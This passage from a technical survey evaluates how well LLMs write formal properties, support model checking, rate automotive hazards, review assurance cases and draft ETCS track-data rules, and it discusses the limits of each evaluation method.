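In two further cases, Claude wrote suitable properties but swapped them, so each was attached to the other's requirement.

These errors have different consequences. If the weight assumption is missing, the worst likely result is a counterexample with a weightless aircraft, which an engineer can dismiss. An assumption that is too strong is more dangerous, because the checker excludes runs that could happen. A misreading can produce a false alarm or a false pass.

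The existing properties weren't perfect either. In one, an engineer had connected a signal to the constant 0 instead of the output of a "+1" operation, so the checker ignored cases in which an input exceeded 50. Claude didn't make this mistake. A mismatch between Claude's property and the engineer's is therefore a reason to check both.

The choice of LLM mattered a lot. OpenAI's LLM produced 23 assertions with errors, and these often failed to compile. Both LLMs are now old, though, and errors that stop compilation are easy to notice, whereas the swapped properties did compile.

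### LLMs connected to a checker

UPPAAi gives an LLM direct access to UPPAAL, the checker for timed automata. The LLM proposes models and properties, UPPAAL checks them, and the user decides the requirements. Dolog and colleagues, who include developers of UPPAAL, report seven case studies with Claude.

In one example, a conveyor system was meant to push black boxes off the belt and let red boxes travel to the end. When a sensor detected a black box, the controller restarted a clock, and a piston pushed when the clock reached 75. But a second black box could follow just 10 time units later and restart the clock, so the first box passed the piston untouched. Claude suspected this, confirmed it with UPPAAL, and gave each black box its own timer.

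To test whether the properties could detect errors, the team deliberately broke the repaired model. The properties failed, as they should, with one timer for three black boxes and with four timers for five.

In this case, the user wanted to know whether every box ends up in the right place. That property failed, but only because the model allows one component to wait forever. The session therefore checked a weaker but defensible property, that every box is in the right place whenever the system comes to rest. A system that never comes to rest would satisfy this property trivially, so UPPAAL also had to confirm that the intended final state can be reached.

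UPPAAL exposed several errors in Claude's analysis. In a model of a mutual exclusion protocol, which stops two processes from using the same resource at once, Claude predicted that removing a time limit would break the exclusion. UPPAAL showed that the exclusion still held, but that the system could now get stuck. For a network schedule, Claude predicted that a message would miss its deadline in 1 of 64 cases, but UPPAAL found 2. Claude had also written a version of the network model for estimating probabilities. It contained three defects, which were discovered because the estimates contradicted the exhaustive search or Claude's own predictions.

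Each case was a single session, and Dolog and colleagues call their conclusions judgements rather than measurements. In the network case, the result depended on how clock errors were modelled. The schedule tolerated small deviations when errors stayed correlated over time, but with independent errors at every event it failed even when the clocks were perfect. UPPAAL can't determine which of these models fits the real hardware.

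In *Validating Design-Intent System Specification Models with State-of-the-art Large Language Models* (2024), Outzen, Oppermann and colleagues from Airbus and the University of Magdeburg proposed adding a step before model checking. A system model would be exported as text, and an LLM would compare the system model's components and interfaces with the written specification. The LLM would then check that everything a safety requirement mentions exists in the system model. Only after that would the requirement become a property for the model checker.

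This could catch a requirement about an emergency handle that the door controller doesn't have. It wouldn't catch the vacuous property about the button, because the button and the door are both in the model. The proposal has no experiment, and it leaves open how to handle long documents and how much manual work would remain. Tim Gonschorek, one of its authors, later published tests on Simulink models with colleagues. Newcomb and Ochoa's summary is that the tests succeeded in extracting, matching and validating components and connections. These tests cover a model's structure and leave its behaviour to the checker.

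### Does the formula say what the requirement meant?

The main objection to this approach is that no procedure can prove that a formula expresses what the requirement's author meant, although a single example can show that it doesn't. Shashank (2026), in *FCP*, calls this question *fidelity* and distinguishes it from *conformance*, which is whether the design satisfies the formula.

The usual reply is to have a person review the properties, which are much shorter than the design model. This review is probably necessary, but it could miss the error in the weakened door property. The property sounds reasonable when translated back into English, and a reviewer will see what is wrong only if they remember that opening the door clears the request.

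Tools can automate some of this work. In a vacuity check, the model checker searches for a run that meets the property's condition. This takes little effort and would have exposed the flaw in the property about the button, so there are few good reasons to omit it.

Seeded errors can expose weakened properties. If an engineer removes "the train is stopped" from the Open rule of the original controller and runs the checker again, □(moving → closed) fails, as it should, but the weakened version still passes. *Closing the Loop on LLM-Generated RTL Assertions with Quality-Aware Formal Verification* (2026) scores properties for hardware designs by the share of valid seeded errors they detect. If two of 20 seeded errors are invalid and the properties detect 15 of the rest, the score is 15/18, or 83%.

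In that method, the LLM receives the undetected errors and strengthens its properties. The seeded errors are departures from the current design, so if that design is already faulty, the LLM may write properties that describe the fault as correct behaviour. A high score also doesn't show that a property is right in every detail, because a property with < instead of ≤ would detect most seeded errors just as well as the correct one.

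Shashank adds a second, independent formalisation. Suppose the requirement says that the door "never opens while the train is moving". One LLM formalises this as "no Open event happens while the train is moving", and another as "the door is never open while the train is moving". If trains could depart with an open door, only the second formula would fail. A tool can automatically find a run where this happens, and the author of the requirement then decides whether the train may leave with its door open, which requires no knowledge of formal logic.

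The same comparison can reveal requirements that contradict each other. In one of Shashank's examples, an online shop offers free shipping on orders of $50 or more and also requires that adding items never lowers the total. A $49.99 basket costs $54.98 with shipping and a $50 basket costs $50, so no program can satisfy both rules. Three LLMs identified the conflict, resolved it in three different ways, and passed the tests they had written.

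Shashank tested the method on four hardware designs. Engineers who accepted a requirement whenever the LLM's own assertions passed would have accepted 23% of the requirements that the designs violated, while the method accepted none. In ten programming tasks with 33 violations, engineers relying on the LLMs' own tests would have accepted all 33, while the method accepted three. All three came from one task, in which both formalisations and all three LLMs used the same interpretation of an ambiguous phrase. A single author developed and evaluated the method, so the rates may not hold for other projects. But the three failures fit the evidence that different LLMs tend to make the same mistakes, and they suggest that a person should write at least one of the formalisations.

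None of these replies supplies a property that nobody thought of. Seeded errors help a little, since an error that no property detects may point to behaviour that no requirement covers. Newcomb and Ochoa also describe a study in which GPT-4 proposed properties for UPPAAL models. The study recommends that developers write their own list first and then use the LLM to look for gaps.

### Why continuous and nonlinear models are difficult

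The door controller has only eight combinations of values, but a single Simulink signal is usually a 64-bit number with about 18 billion billion possible values, so no tool can list the states of an ordinary Simulink model. Checkers instead translate the model and the property into constraints, and a solver looks for values that satisfy the model but violate the property.

Solvers are good at linear arithmetic, such as adding signals or multiplying one by a constant. Each switch splits the problem into two cases, which is manageable if there aren't too many switches. Multiplying two varying signals is much harder. No algorithm can solve all such constraints over whole numbers. Algorithms exist for real numbers but quickly become too slow, and there is again no general algorithm once a model contains sines and cosines. Computers store each number in a fixed number of bits, so a solver could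 in theory always get an answer by working through the multiplication bit by bit, but this can take far too long.

*Bit-Precise Conformance Testing of Simulink Model Checkers* shows how letting some inputs vary over a range affects checking time for single blocks. A checker called SMTMC took 429 seconds for 175 tests of a two-input addition block with fixed inputs, and 412 seconds when some inputs could vary. For 170 tests of a two-input multiplication block, the same change raised the time from 413 to 5,940 seconds.

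Blocks with memory are even harder to check, because a bounded check needs a copy of the constraints for each time step. The integrator's ten-second requirement covers 100 steps of 0.1 seconds. In the same study, the 2025 version of MathWorks's checker exceeded its five-minute limit in 97 of 179 tests on a discrete integrator block, even though each test covered only three steps.

Some Simulink blocks also change continuously, following differential equations that the simulator approximates in small steps. A checker can analyse this approximation, but then the proof doesn't directly cover the continuous system. Alternatively, it can calculate a region guaranteed to contain every true path. This region tends to grow over time and may eventually include unsafe states that the system never reaches.

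In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, the type of model mattered much more than who had written the properties:

| Models | Requirements | Verdicts: CoCoSim | Verdicts: MathWorks's checker | Verdicts: Claude and ESBMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal monitor, state machine, integrator, regulators, airspeed monitor | 34 | 26 | 21 | 26 |
| Guidance, neural network, control blending, rotation matrices | 24 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

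Wang and colleagues attribute most of the missing verdicts to solvers timing out rather than to badly written properties. A better LLM would therefore not help much, except perhaps by simplifying the design model.

A common response is to simplify the model, and LLMs already do this. In one of the UPPAAi sessions, Claude shortened the lanes in a traffic model from 700 to 120 so that the checker could finish. The proof then applies to the shorter lanes, and someone has to argue that the length doesn't matter. If an engineer gives the checker an LLM's slice of a Simulink model, the proof is only as reliable as the evidence that the slice represents the full model, and the sign-agreement test on 40 inputs would be weak evidence of that.

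### Checkers that disagree with the simulator

Even when a checker finishes, it may have analysed something slightly different from what the simulator runs. Wang and colleagues found an example in the model with three redundant signals, which picks the middle value by choosing the one closest to the average. If the values are about 2 × 10²⁴, 2 and almost zero, the average is enormous, and the 2 is only slightly closer to it than the near-zero value is. CoCoSim calculated with exact fractions and found no error. But computer arithmetic rounds both distances to the same number, and the model picks the near-zero value instead of the 2. ESBMC reproduces this rounding and found the error, which a test run confirmed.

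Whole numbers can cause similar trouble. A signed 8-bit signal holds values up to 127. In Simulink, 127 × 2 gives either 127 or −2, depending on a setting of the multiplication block. A checker that uses ordinary arithmetic would get 254.

The conformance tests of June 2026 checked for such differences systematically. For each test, a program built a model with a single block, ran it in Simulink, and recorded the output. It then ran the checker to try to prove that the same inputs produce exactly that output. MathWorks's checker failed only a few tests. In most of these it gave no verdict because it doesn't support infinite numbers, so a user would at least notice the problem.

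A second round of tests, which allowed some inputs to vary over a range (for example, "at most 10.1" instead of exactly 10.1), gave more worrying results. The simulator runs only one input at a time and can't check a whole range, so the researchers compared MathWorks's checker with SMTMC. The two agreed in 80% of the tests with the 2020 version and 90% with the 2025 version. Many disagreements were timeouts or undecided results. But in 57 tests with the older version and 101 with the newer one, MathWorks's checker declared a property valid although a run that reached infinity violated it. The number rose because the newer version reached a verdict in many tests that the older one had left undecided.

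SMTMC passed every comparison with the simulator, but the researchers had repeatedly used these tests to find and fix its bugs, and one of them works for the company that sells it. Tests of single blocks could also miss errors that appear only when blocks interact.

The simulator can also be wrong, since two earlier testing tools together found 17 new bugs in Simulink. If a checker and the simulator give different results for a block, an assessor may have to find out which result matches the behaviour of the code that will run on the train or aircraft.

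## Comparison with experts where nothing can be executed

When two formal tools disagree about a block, an engineer can run the generated code to see which was right, but nobody can run a hazard list, a severity rating or a safety argument. Fault injection shows what a listed failure does to the modelled system, but not how badly a collision would injure a pedestrian. Researchers therefore score an LLM on such work by comparing its output with what experts wrote, or by asking experts to rate it. Both methods use expert judgement as the standard, although experts overlook things and contradict each other.

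### Scoring one list against another

Suppose engineers list ten hazards for a train door and an LLM lists twelve. A marker compares the lists and finds seven hazards in both. *Precision* (P) is the share of the LLM's items that match, here 7/12 or 58%. *Recall* (R) is the share of the engineers' items that the LLM found, here 7/10 or 70%. Studies often combine the two into the *F1 score*, 2PR/(P + R), which is 0.64 here. An assessor should care more about recall, because it reflects the three hazards that the LLM missed.

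Recall depends on how strictly the marker matches hazards. For example, the engineers may have written "door opens while the train is moving" and the LLM "passenger falls from a moving train". The second is a consequence of the failure described in the first, so a strict marker might not accept them as the same hazard. If the marker rejected two of the seven matches, recall would fall to 50%. The calculation also weights all hazards equally, so missing a minor hazard lowers recall as much as missing a fatal one.

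The LLM's other five items count as errors, whether or not they are wrong. Suppose the engineers review them and accept two as real hazards they had missed, for example that the door closes on a bag strap and the train drags the passenger along. The full list now has twelve hazards. The LLM found nine of them (75%), and its precision is also 75%. The engineers found ten, so their recall, which was 100% by definition, drops to 83%. Without this second review, a study counts the LLM's most useful findings, the hazards the engineers missed, as errors.

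There may also be hazards that neither side found. Software inspectors sometimes use a method that biologists use to count animals to estimate how many defects they have missed. If two searches are independent, the total is roughly the product of the two counts divided by the overlap. Here that is 10 × 9 / 7, or about 13, which would leave one hazard undiscovered. But the searches probably aren't independent, because LLMs learn from text that engineers wrote. Both are therefore likely to miss an unusual hazard, so the real number missed would be higher.

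In some studies, experts judge each answer directly, with no reference list to compare it with. In an early example, *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?*, Diemert and Weber (2023) asked ChatGPT 78 questions about three versions of a water heater. They based the questions on STPA, a method for examining what happens if each command a controller can give is, for instance, missing, given too early or stopped too soon. They then labelled every word of the answers as useful, correct but not useful, or incorrect. They found something useful in 64% of the answers and something incorrect in 59%. The share of incorrect words rose from about 11% for the simplest heater to about 36% for the most complex one.

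Those percentages are out of date, but scoring a better LLM the same way would still give something like precision and no recall. The analysts had also supplied the questions, so ChatGPT didn't have to work out which commands to examine. *Large language models powered system safety assessment* (Kaya, Bovell and Sujan, 2025) reports weaknesses in the whole analyses that both ChatGPT and Gemini carried out unaided.

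### When the experts disagree

Ratings need a different measure. Two people who mostly choose the same popular grade will often agree by accident, so studies report *Cohen's kappa*:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is how often the raters agreed, and pₑ is how often they would agree by chance if each kept using the grades in the same proportions. Perfect agreement gives 1, and chance agreement gives 0.

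*Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner, 2026) examines 172 *defeaters*, which are reasons to doubt a claim in an assurance case. GPT-4 had written them for an earlier study by another team, about two real systems, a car's adaptive cruise control and the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider. Two reviewers graded three parts of each defeater from 0 to 2: what the flaw is, where in the argument it lies, and why it matters.

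For the "why" part of the 75 cruise-control defeaters, the reviewers gave the same grade 42 times, so pₒ is 0.56. The first reviewer gave grades 0, 1 and 2 to 1, 19 and 55 defeaters, and the second to 1, 24 and 50. Chance agreement is therefore

pₑ = (1 × 1 + 19 × 24 + 55 × 50) / 75² = 0.57

and κ is −0.02. The reviewers agreed slightly less often than chance would predict. Their best result on any part of either case was 0.44.

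Kappa can be low despite frequent agreement when one grade dominates, because chance agreement is then high. But even without correcting for chance, these reviewers differed on 44% of the defeaters. An LLM that reproduced the first reviewer's grades perfectly would score 56% when measured against the second reviewer's grades.

Diemert and Weber report a much higher kappa of 0.89. They calculated it after discussing their ratings and changing some of them, so it shows that two colleagues could settle their differences but not that another pair of analysts would reach the same ratings.

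### SAFARI: 3,000 hazard ratings from car projects

Car engineers rate each hazardous event on three scales. *Severity* (S0 to S3) is how badly people could be hurt, *exposure* (E0 to E4) is how likely the driving situation is, and *controllability* (C0 to C3) is how hard it would be for the driver or others to avoid harm. A table in ISO 26262 converts the three grades into an ASIL, and the result is the same as adding the numbers. A total of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. A lower total, or a zero on any scale, gives QM, meaning ordinary quality management is enough. Engineers choose the three grades by judgement, and an error of one grade can move the result by one ASIL.

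Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFARI*, tested LLMs on 3,000 such ratings from industrial projects, which certified safety engineers had produced in workshops. For the benchmark, two engineers reviewed each case and agreed on about 90% of the annotations, and a senior engineer settled the rest. Every case concerns the same malfunction, unintended drive force, but the situation varies, including the road layout, weather, speeds, other traffic and distances.

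The researchers evaluated nine LLMs, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on 1,000 test cases. Each prompt contained three solved examples that a program had retrieved from the rest of the data. They prompted for the answer in one version and for written reasoning first in the other.

In the first task, the LLM described the hazardous event, the resulting hazard and the people at risk. Another LLM scored these descriptions against the engineers' versions, and the researchers rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1. Most scores for the people at risk were above 0.9, as expected, because the input already names the other road user and states whether the car has a driver. The best score for the hazardous event was only 0.2. Wu and colleagues conclude that LLMs are much better at describing hazards than at rating them, but this conclusion is based on the easier parts of the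 description.

They attribute the low scores to missing context. In one of their examples, a car at 40 km/h follows another car 33 metres ahead. The engineers wrote that the car unexpectedly produces drive force on a downhill urban road and hits the car in front. The LLM wrote that it accelerates on a straight urban road and hits the car in front. The slope matters because a car is harder to stop downhill. But the scenario printed in the paper doesn't say that the road is downhill or straight, so the engineers may have had information about the slope that the LLM didn't.

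In the second task, the LLM graded severity, exposure and controllability. Wu and colleagues report *macro-F1*, the average of the F1 scores for each grade. It is low for an LLM that always gives the most common answer. Suppose 60 of 100 cases are QM and the rest are ASIL A, B or C. An LLM that always answers QM is right 60% of the time, but its F1 is 0.75 for QM and zero for the other three grades, so its macro-F1 is 0.19.

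| | Best LLM | Best macro-F1 | Macro-F1 of simple rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Qwen3.5-397B | 0.318 | 0.113 |
| Severity | GPT-5.5 | 0.514 | 0.444 |
| Controllability | GPT-5.5 | 0.216 | 0.145 |
| ASIL | GPT-5.5 | 0.261 | 0.171 |

The simple rules in the last column are a short conventional program. For example, it assigns severity S3 to any case with a pedestrian or cyclist and otherwise bases severity on the difference in speed. For controllability, it assigns C2 if the car has no driver or the other road user is closer than the safe distance, and C0 otherwise. The nine LLMs and two prompts made 18 combinations, and the rules beat 13 of them on controllability and 12 on severity.

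GPT-5.5 assigned the right ASIL in 41.5% of cases. Qwen3.5-122B got 53.3% right when it wrote out its reasoning, but its macro-F1 was lower, probably because it often gave the common answer QM.

The direction of an error matters more to an assessor than the average. In another of the paper's examples, a car is slowing down at 40 km/h and a pedestrian or cyclist is crossing 33 metres ahead, about three seconds away. The engineers graded this S3, E4 and C1, which adds up to 8 and gives ASIL B. The LLM chose C3 instead of C1, which gives ASIL D. That error would make development more expensive, but not less safe. The opposite error, rating a case as QM when the engineers had assigned it an ASIL, means the standard's safety requirements no longer apply to that case. The nine LLMs together did this in 14.9% of such cases, and in 41.0% when the prompt asked for written reasoning. For ASIL C, the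 highest grade in the data, the rate rose from 10.8% to 39.2%. A carmaker that relied on such a rating would also skip the independent assessment that ISO 26262 requires at ASIL C.

These results are bad, but the benchmark may account for some of the shortfall. How easily a driver can control unwanted drive force depends on how strong the force is and how good the brakes are. The engineers in the workshops presumably knew their vehicle, while the LLM received eleven fields about the situation. No human was tested on the same eleven fields. The 90% agreement between reviewers can't replace a human score, because the reviewers were checking existing annotations, which tends to produce more agreement than grading from scratch.

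SAFARI also doesn't test whether an LLM can find hazards, because the prompt states the malfunction and the situation, and the LLM fills in the rest of the row. In a real analysis, engineers first have to decide which rows the table needs, and they can miss some.

Seldon's *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models* (2025), a paper for the 2026 Safety-Critical Systems Symposium, comes closer to this. LLMs produced hazard analyses, safety goals and functional safety requirements from descriptions of real systems. Seldon compared these with experienced engineers' work for relevance, completeness and compliance with safety principles, and concluded that LLMs can help with documentation, traceability and passing on knowledge, but don't replace human expertise. Such a comparison still measures completeness only against what the engineers thought of.

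### Reviewing an assurance case

An assessor's work is closer to reviewing an argument than to writing one. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash as reviewers of assurance cases. The cases were tree diagrams in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), where smaller claims, themselves backed by evidence, support a top claim such as "the system is safe". The researchers converted each diagram to structured text before giving it to the LLMs.

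They took four review criteria from the GSN standard. A reviewer should be able to trace how the evidence supports each claim, the structure should be free of formal errors, the wording should be complete and unambiguous, and the argument should withstand attempts to defeat it. For each criterion they wrote rules with a fixed format. The LLM had to report each problem as an issue, give the label of the element concerned, describe the problem and suggest a correction. For the last criterion, it also had to list defeaters and the elements they challenge.

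The LLMs reviewed four assurance cases with three kinds of prompt, five times each, producing 960 reviews. Yu and colleagues had no list of the real flaws, so they couldn't calculate precision or recall. One of them rated every review from 1 (best) to 5, following guidelines that two of them had developed on a sample. The averages below are for the prompt with step-by-step rules and a worked example.

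| | Informative | Free of hallucination | Useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.3 | 2.2 | 3.1 |
| GPT-4o | 1.5 | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.6 |

The reviews were well explained but only moderately useful. A common fault was raising objections about documents that the assurance case cites but the LLM hadn't received. Without the rules or the example, every LLM's reviews were less useful, with average usefulness scores between 3.4 and 4.4.

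One of the assurance cases was for an infusion pump, which delivers painkillers to a patient. Two claims in the case had the same label, G3. The claim that the design prevents underinfusion had supporting evidence, but the claim that it prevents overinfusion had none. DeepSeek-R1 correctly reported the missing evidence for the overinfusion claim, while Gemini reported that both claims lacked evidence. If Gemini had instead accepted both, a pump that can overdose a patient would have passed this part of the review.

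Duplicate labels and unsupported claims are the only part of the task with an exact answer. The LLMs consistently found at least half of the duplicates but not always all of them, and they sometimes missed every unsupported claim. A short conventional program would find every instance of both, so it would make sense to use one for this part and leave the LLM the criteria that need judgement. However, the study can't show how many flaws the LLMs missed on those criteria.

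Yu and colleagues conclude that LLMs can help by pointing out possible problems, and that human reviewers must still correct and complete the reviews. The four LLMs are old now, and newer ones would probably hallucinate less, but the same test would still not count the problems they miss. A better test would plant known flaws in sound assurance cases, as engineers do with design models, and count how many the LLM finds.

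### NASA's objections

Mallory Graydon and Sarah Lehman, who work on safety-critical avionics at NASA, looked for scientific support for using LLMs in certification arguments. Their paper, *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* (2025), covers 14 works, some of which used LLMs to write arguments and others to look for defeaters or turn arguments into formal logic. Only eight described a study of how well this worked, and they concluded that none had demonstrated that it does.

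Four of the works gave the LLM a quiz. One group asked 13 knowledge questions, such as how many kinds of element a goal structure has, and set six small writing tasks. The answers to the knowledge questions are in public online manuals. A person who answers them correctly has probably learned the notation and can use it, but an LLM may reproduce the manual without being able to judge an argument.

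Six works checked whether an LLM could reproduce something that people had written. In one, assessors compared an LLM's defeaters with existing ones for 58 propositions about the Large Hadron Collider, and the LLM fully matched more than half. Graydon and Lehman object that the examples in these studies came from papers older than the LLMs' training data, so the LLMs may have seen the answers. They also doubt that the examples are worth reproducing, because most were small academic cases that leave out much of what real safety work requires. They see no evidence of an ability that extends to complete safety arguments in any field.

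Their other objections concern the whole process. An LLM should sometimes be compared with engineers using a checklist of common defeaters, which might help them as much at lower cost. If the hard part of an analysis is working it out, automating the task of writing it down saves little. Supervising an LLM is also a different task from doing the analysis, and nobody has shown that people are good at this supervision.

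SAFARI partly addresses the concerns about toy examples and memorisation. Its cases come from industrial projects, although each is reduced to a few fields. The original analyses were internal company documents, so the nine LLMs are unlikely to have trained on them. Their low scores also suggest that they hadn't memorised the answers. However, the dataset is now public, so developers may train later LLMs on it.

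SAFARI covers one malfunction in one industry and contains no safety arguments, so the objection about generalisation remains. It does compare LLMs with simple rules, which beat most of the 18 combinations of LLM and prompt on severity and controllability. But it doesn't compare engineers who have an LLM with engineers who have a checklist, so it can't show whether an LLM would improve a real hazard analysis.

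Most of the same objections apply to Yu and colleagues' study, which appeared six months after Graydon and Lehman's talk. Its assurance cases came from published papers, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that some could be in the training data. The largest case has 76 elements, whereas they note that a safety case for air traffic control can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents.

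### A second LLM as the judge

Experts are expensive, so researchers look for automatic replacements, most commonly a second LLM that marks the first one's work. SAFARI used Qwen3.6-Max as the judge. On a sample of 180 outputs, its scores correlated strongly with those of certified engineers, with rank correlations between 0.81 and 0.95. Wu and colleagues also had GPT-5.5 mark the Qwen outputs, to check whether the judge favoured LLMs from its own family. GPT-5.5 agreed with the engineers about as well as Qwen3.6-Max did.

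This correlation is good evidence that the judge can tell better answers from worse ones, but it doesn't show that the judge gives the right scores. If engineers gave four answers 2, 3, 4 and 5 points and the judge gave them 1, 2, 3 and 4, the correlation would be perfect although the two never agreed. The judge may rank answers well but mark too harshly, which could explain some of the very low scores for hazardous events.

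A bigger limitation is that this judge was given the engineers' answer. An assessor with a new product has no such answer and would need a judge that works without one. The assurance case study tested this kind of judge by having its LLMs also grade each case from 1 (perfect) to 5. Their average grades were similar, mostly around 3. But on individual cases their agreement, measured with a version of kappa for more than two raters, was between −0.16 and 0.15, so a case's grade depended largely on which LLM gave it.

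Rohlinger and colleagues tried a cheaper judge, a small classifier trained on defeaters that the two reviewers had graded the same. They report an average F1 of 0.84 on defeaters where the reviewers had disagreed, but this score appears to count a match with either reviewer. Wherever the two disagreed about "what" or "why" in the test set, one had given a 1 and the other a 2, so any grade except 0 would match one of them. The classifier gave a 2 for "why" to 40 of the 42 cruise-control defeaters. Compared with one reviewer at a time, its F1 on these two parts was between 0.43 and 0.69. The classifier is more consistent than the reviewers, but this doesn't show that it is accurate, because a judge that approves nearly everything would also be consistent.

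### Repetition and stated confidence

Users can also ask an LLM the same question several times, or ask how sure it is. Lybeck, Yadav and colleagues tried both at Idaho National Laboratory with an assistant based on GPT-4o (*Role of Uncertainty Quantification in the Explainability of Large Language Models*, 2025). They worded a question about the stiffness of Inconel 690, an alloy used in nuclear plants, in three ways. The answers were 211, 207 and 208 gigapascals, all reasonable at room temperature. But none of them mentioned temperature, and at 2,000 °F the stiffness is only 125.5 gigapascals.

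They then asked three times how stress affects the time control room operators need for an action. All three answers were that stress slows operators down. They left out that some kinds of acute stress make people act faster and make more errors, which could matter a lot for safety. The researchers call the answers correct in common situations but incomplete.

Repeating a question reveals an omission only if some answers include what others leave out. Merging three of GPT-4's block lists worked because the lists left out different blocks, whereas here every answer had the same gap. Measuring similarity automatically can also hide contradictions between answers. The researchers used cosine similarity, which in its basic form compares how often words occur, and they warn that "the story is about a dog" and "the story is not about a dog" score as nearly identical.

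An LLM's stated confidence is even weaker evidence that its answer is right. The assistant described itself as "highly confident" in a correct answer about the screens that keep debris out of a plant's cooling water. But Lybeck and colleagues point out that LLMs can be just as confident when they are wrong. Stated confidence is useful only if it is *calibrated*, meaning that about 90% of the answers given with 90% confidence are right. Checking this requires a large set of questions with known answers, which hazard analysis lacks.

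### Validators that check the form

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes a hazard analysis tool with stricter controls. An LLM first lists the losses to avoid, the hazards, the controllers and their commands. For each command, a conventional program then creates four slots, one for each way a command can be unsafe under STPA. The LLM must fill every slot with an unsafe action or a reason why none applies. Eight validators, also conventional programs, then check, for example, that each item states a level of confidence, that the report discloses its limitations, that any standard it cites is on a reference list, and that constraints avoid vague words such as "adequate". If a validator finds an error, the tool won't produce a PDF or email the report unless the engineer records a reason for overriding it.

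The LLM can't skip a slot, and it can't cite an invented standard without triggering a warning. But the validators check only how the analysis is written. A constraint that the controller must warn the driver within 200 milliseconds passes the test for measurability, even if the driver needs the warning within 50. A slot marked "not applicable" counts as filled even if the reason given is wrong. In one test, an LLM's answers for eight slots broke off in the middle, and the tool recorded them as not applicable. The log shows this, but a reader who sees only the entries could mistake them for considered judgements.

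The researchers compared five LLMs on an emergency brake, an infusion pump and a drone landing system. With the same instructions and the same validators, Claude Sonnet 4 listed an average of 183 unsafe actions per system and GPT-4o listed 45. A longer list isn't necessarily better, and no safety engineer has scored these analyses. When the researchers used GPT-4o to check whether analyses covered 29 principles of good practice, its results agreed only moderately with those of a keyword-search program (κ = 0.39). Neither method has been checked against experts' judgements.

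Part of the difference between the LLMs probably arises before the validators run. The program creates slots only for the controllers and commands that the LLM has named. If the LLM leaves out the mechanic who can disable the emergency brake for maintenance, the program generates no questions about the mechanic, and the report can still pass all eight checks.

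## Reports from industrial projects in rail and automotive

Some companies now use LLMs on their own engineering data and have conventional programs and engineers check the results. Their reports show which checks people build and what those checks can't cover, but they are weaker evidence of accuracy. In each of the four most detailed rail and automotive reports of 2026, the tool's developers also evaluated it. None of the four compares engineers who had the tool with engineers who didn't. Only the report from the train manufacturer Alstom counts errors on data from past projects.

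### Track data and the five-metre rule

The European Train Control System (ETCS) supervises trains with the help of *balises*, transponders on the track that send passing trains data including gradients, speed limits and how far they may go. These data determine what the software does on a particular line, so a wrong value can be as dangerous as a design fault, even though the data aren't a design model. In 2019 a French high-speed train under ETCS supervision went through a set of points at La Milesse at 165 km/h, where the limit was 100 km/h. The accident investigators recommended using verification, testing and formal-proof tools when assessing how ETCS data are validated.

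Checking up to 100,000 items of such data against 1,000 rules by hand took several months, according to *Documentation & Certification* by CLEARSY, a French company that specialises in formal methods. CLEARSY replaced this work with a solver that applies each rule to all relevant data and lists the violations. The solver is certified as a T2 verification tool for use up to the highest safety level in rail.

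*Validating ETCS Data with the B Mathematical Language* reports progress on ValidAItion, a CLEARSY project in which Claude drafts the rules in mathematical notation from the ETCS specification. The solver applies them, and an engineer must review each draft before the team keeps it. CLEARSY already required a second engineer to review rules written by people.

One rule requires balises in the same group to be at least five metres apart. The track model consists of *edges*, which are stretches of track between two nodes, and it records each balise's position as the distance from the start of its edge. The rule requires the positions of any two balises in the same group and on the same edge to differ by at least 500. The solver multiplies all lengths by 100, so 500 means five metres. If the rule used 5 instead, it would accept balises six centimetres apart. Some early drafts of distance rules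 used unscaled values and failed until the team corrected them.

The finished rule only compares balises on the same edge. If one balise lies two metres before the end of a 100-metre edge and the next lies one metre into the following edge, the rule doesn't compare them, although they are only three metres apart. Removing the same-edge condition wouldn't help, because the rule would then subtract 1 from 98 and get 97 metres. A correct check has to follow the path along the track, and CLEARSY hasn't written it yet. In its drafts, Claude also confused positions along an edge with positions along the whole track.

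The solver can't show whether five metres is the right requirement either. An example on CLEARSY's documentation page sets a maximum distance instead, with beacons less than two metres apart. That may be a loose illustration, but the solver would apply either rule exactly.

### How many rules a program can check

With Claude's help, the team extracted 147 rules from four parts of the ETCS specification. It then sorted them by whether a program could check them using the track model:

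| Subject of the rule | Rules | Checkable? | What a check needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Track geometry | 43 | Yes | Positions of track, signals and balises |
| Content of balise messages | 45 | No | Full decoding of the messages |
| Behaviour of equipment on the train | 30 | No | A simulation of that equipment |
| Operating procedures | 19 | No | Knowledge that isn't in the track data |
| Encoding | 10 | No | Separate tests of the individual bits |

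A program can check 43 of the 147 rules (29%). The team had written 22 of these by July, or 15% of the full list. The path-following version of the balise rule is among the 21 not yet written. The division between rules a program can check and the rest isn't sharp, because the software can already decode four kinds of message and the solver has run three rules about their content.

Of the project's 82 rules, 60 are house rules and consistency checks that don't come from the specification, such as the rule that a balise can't have a negative position. CLEARSY deserves credit for publishing the size of the full list extracted from the specification, 147, because 82 rules would otherwise sound like broad coverage. Any clause Claude overlooked during extraction would be missing from that list too, but CLEARSY's review plan includes comparing the list with the specification.

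### Rules with nothing to check

In a first test, the team took about five minutes to run 42 rules on a station model containing planted errors. The data passed 28 rules and violated seven, and for the other seven the solver found nothing to check. Each violation matched a planted error, but CLEARSY doesn't report how many errors it had planted, so the detection rate is unknown.

One of the seven rules with nothing to check limits the length of loops, which are cables that transmit messages along a stretch of track. The station had no loops, so the run didn't test this rule. Nothing could have violated it, even if its maximum length were wrong. A carelessly designed tool would count all seven rules as passes and report 35 passes instead of 28.

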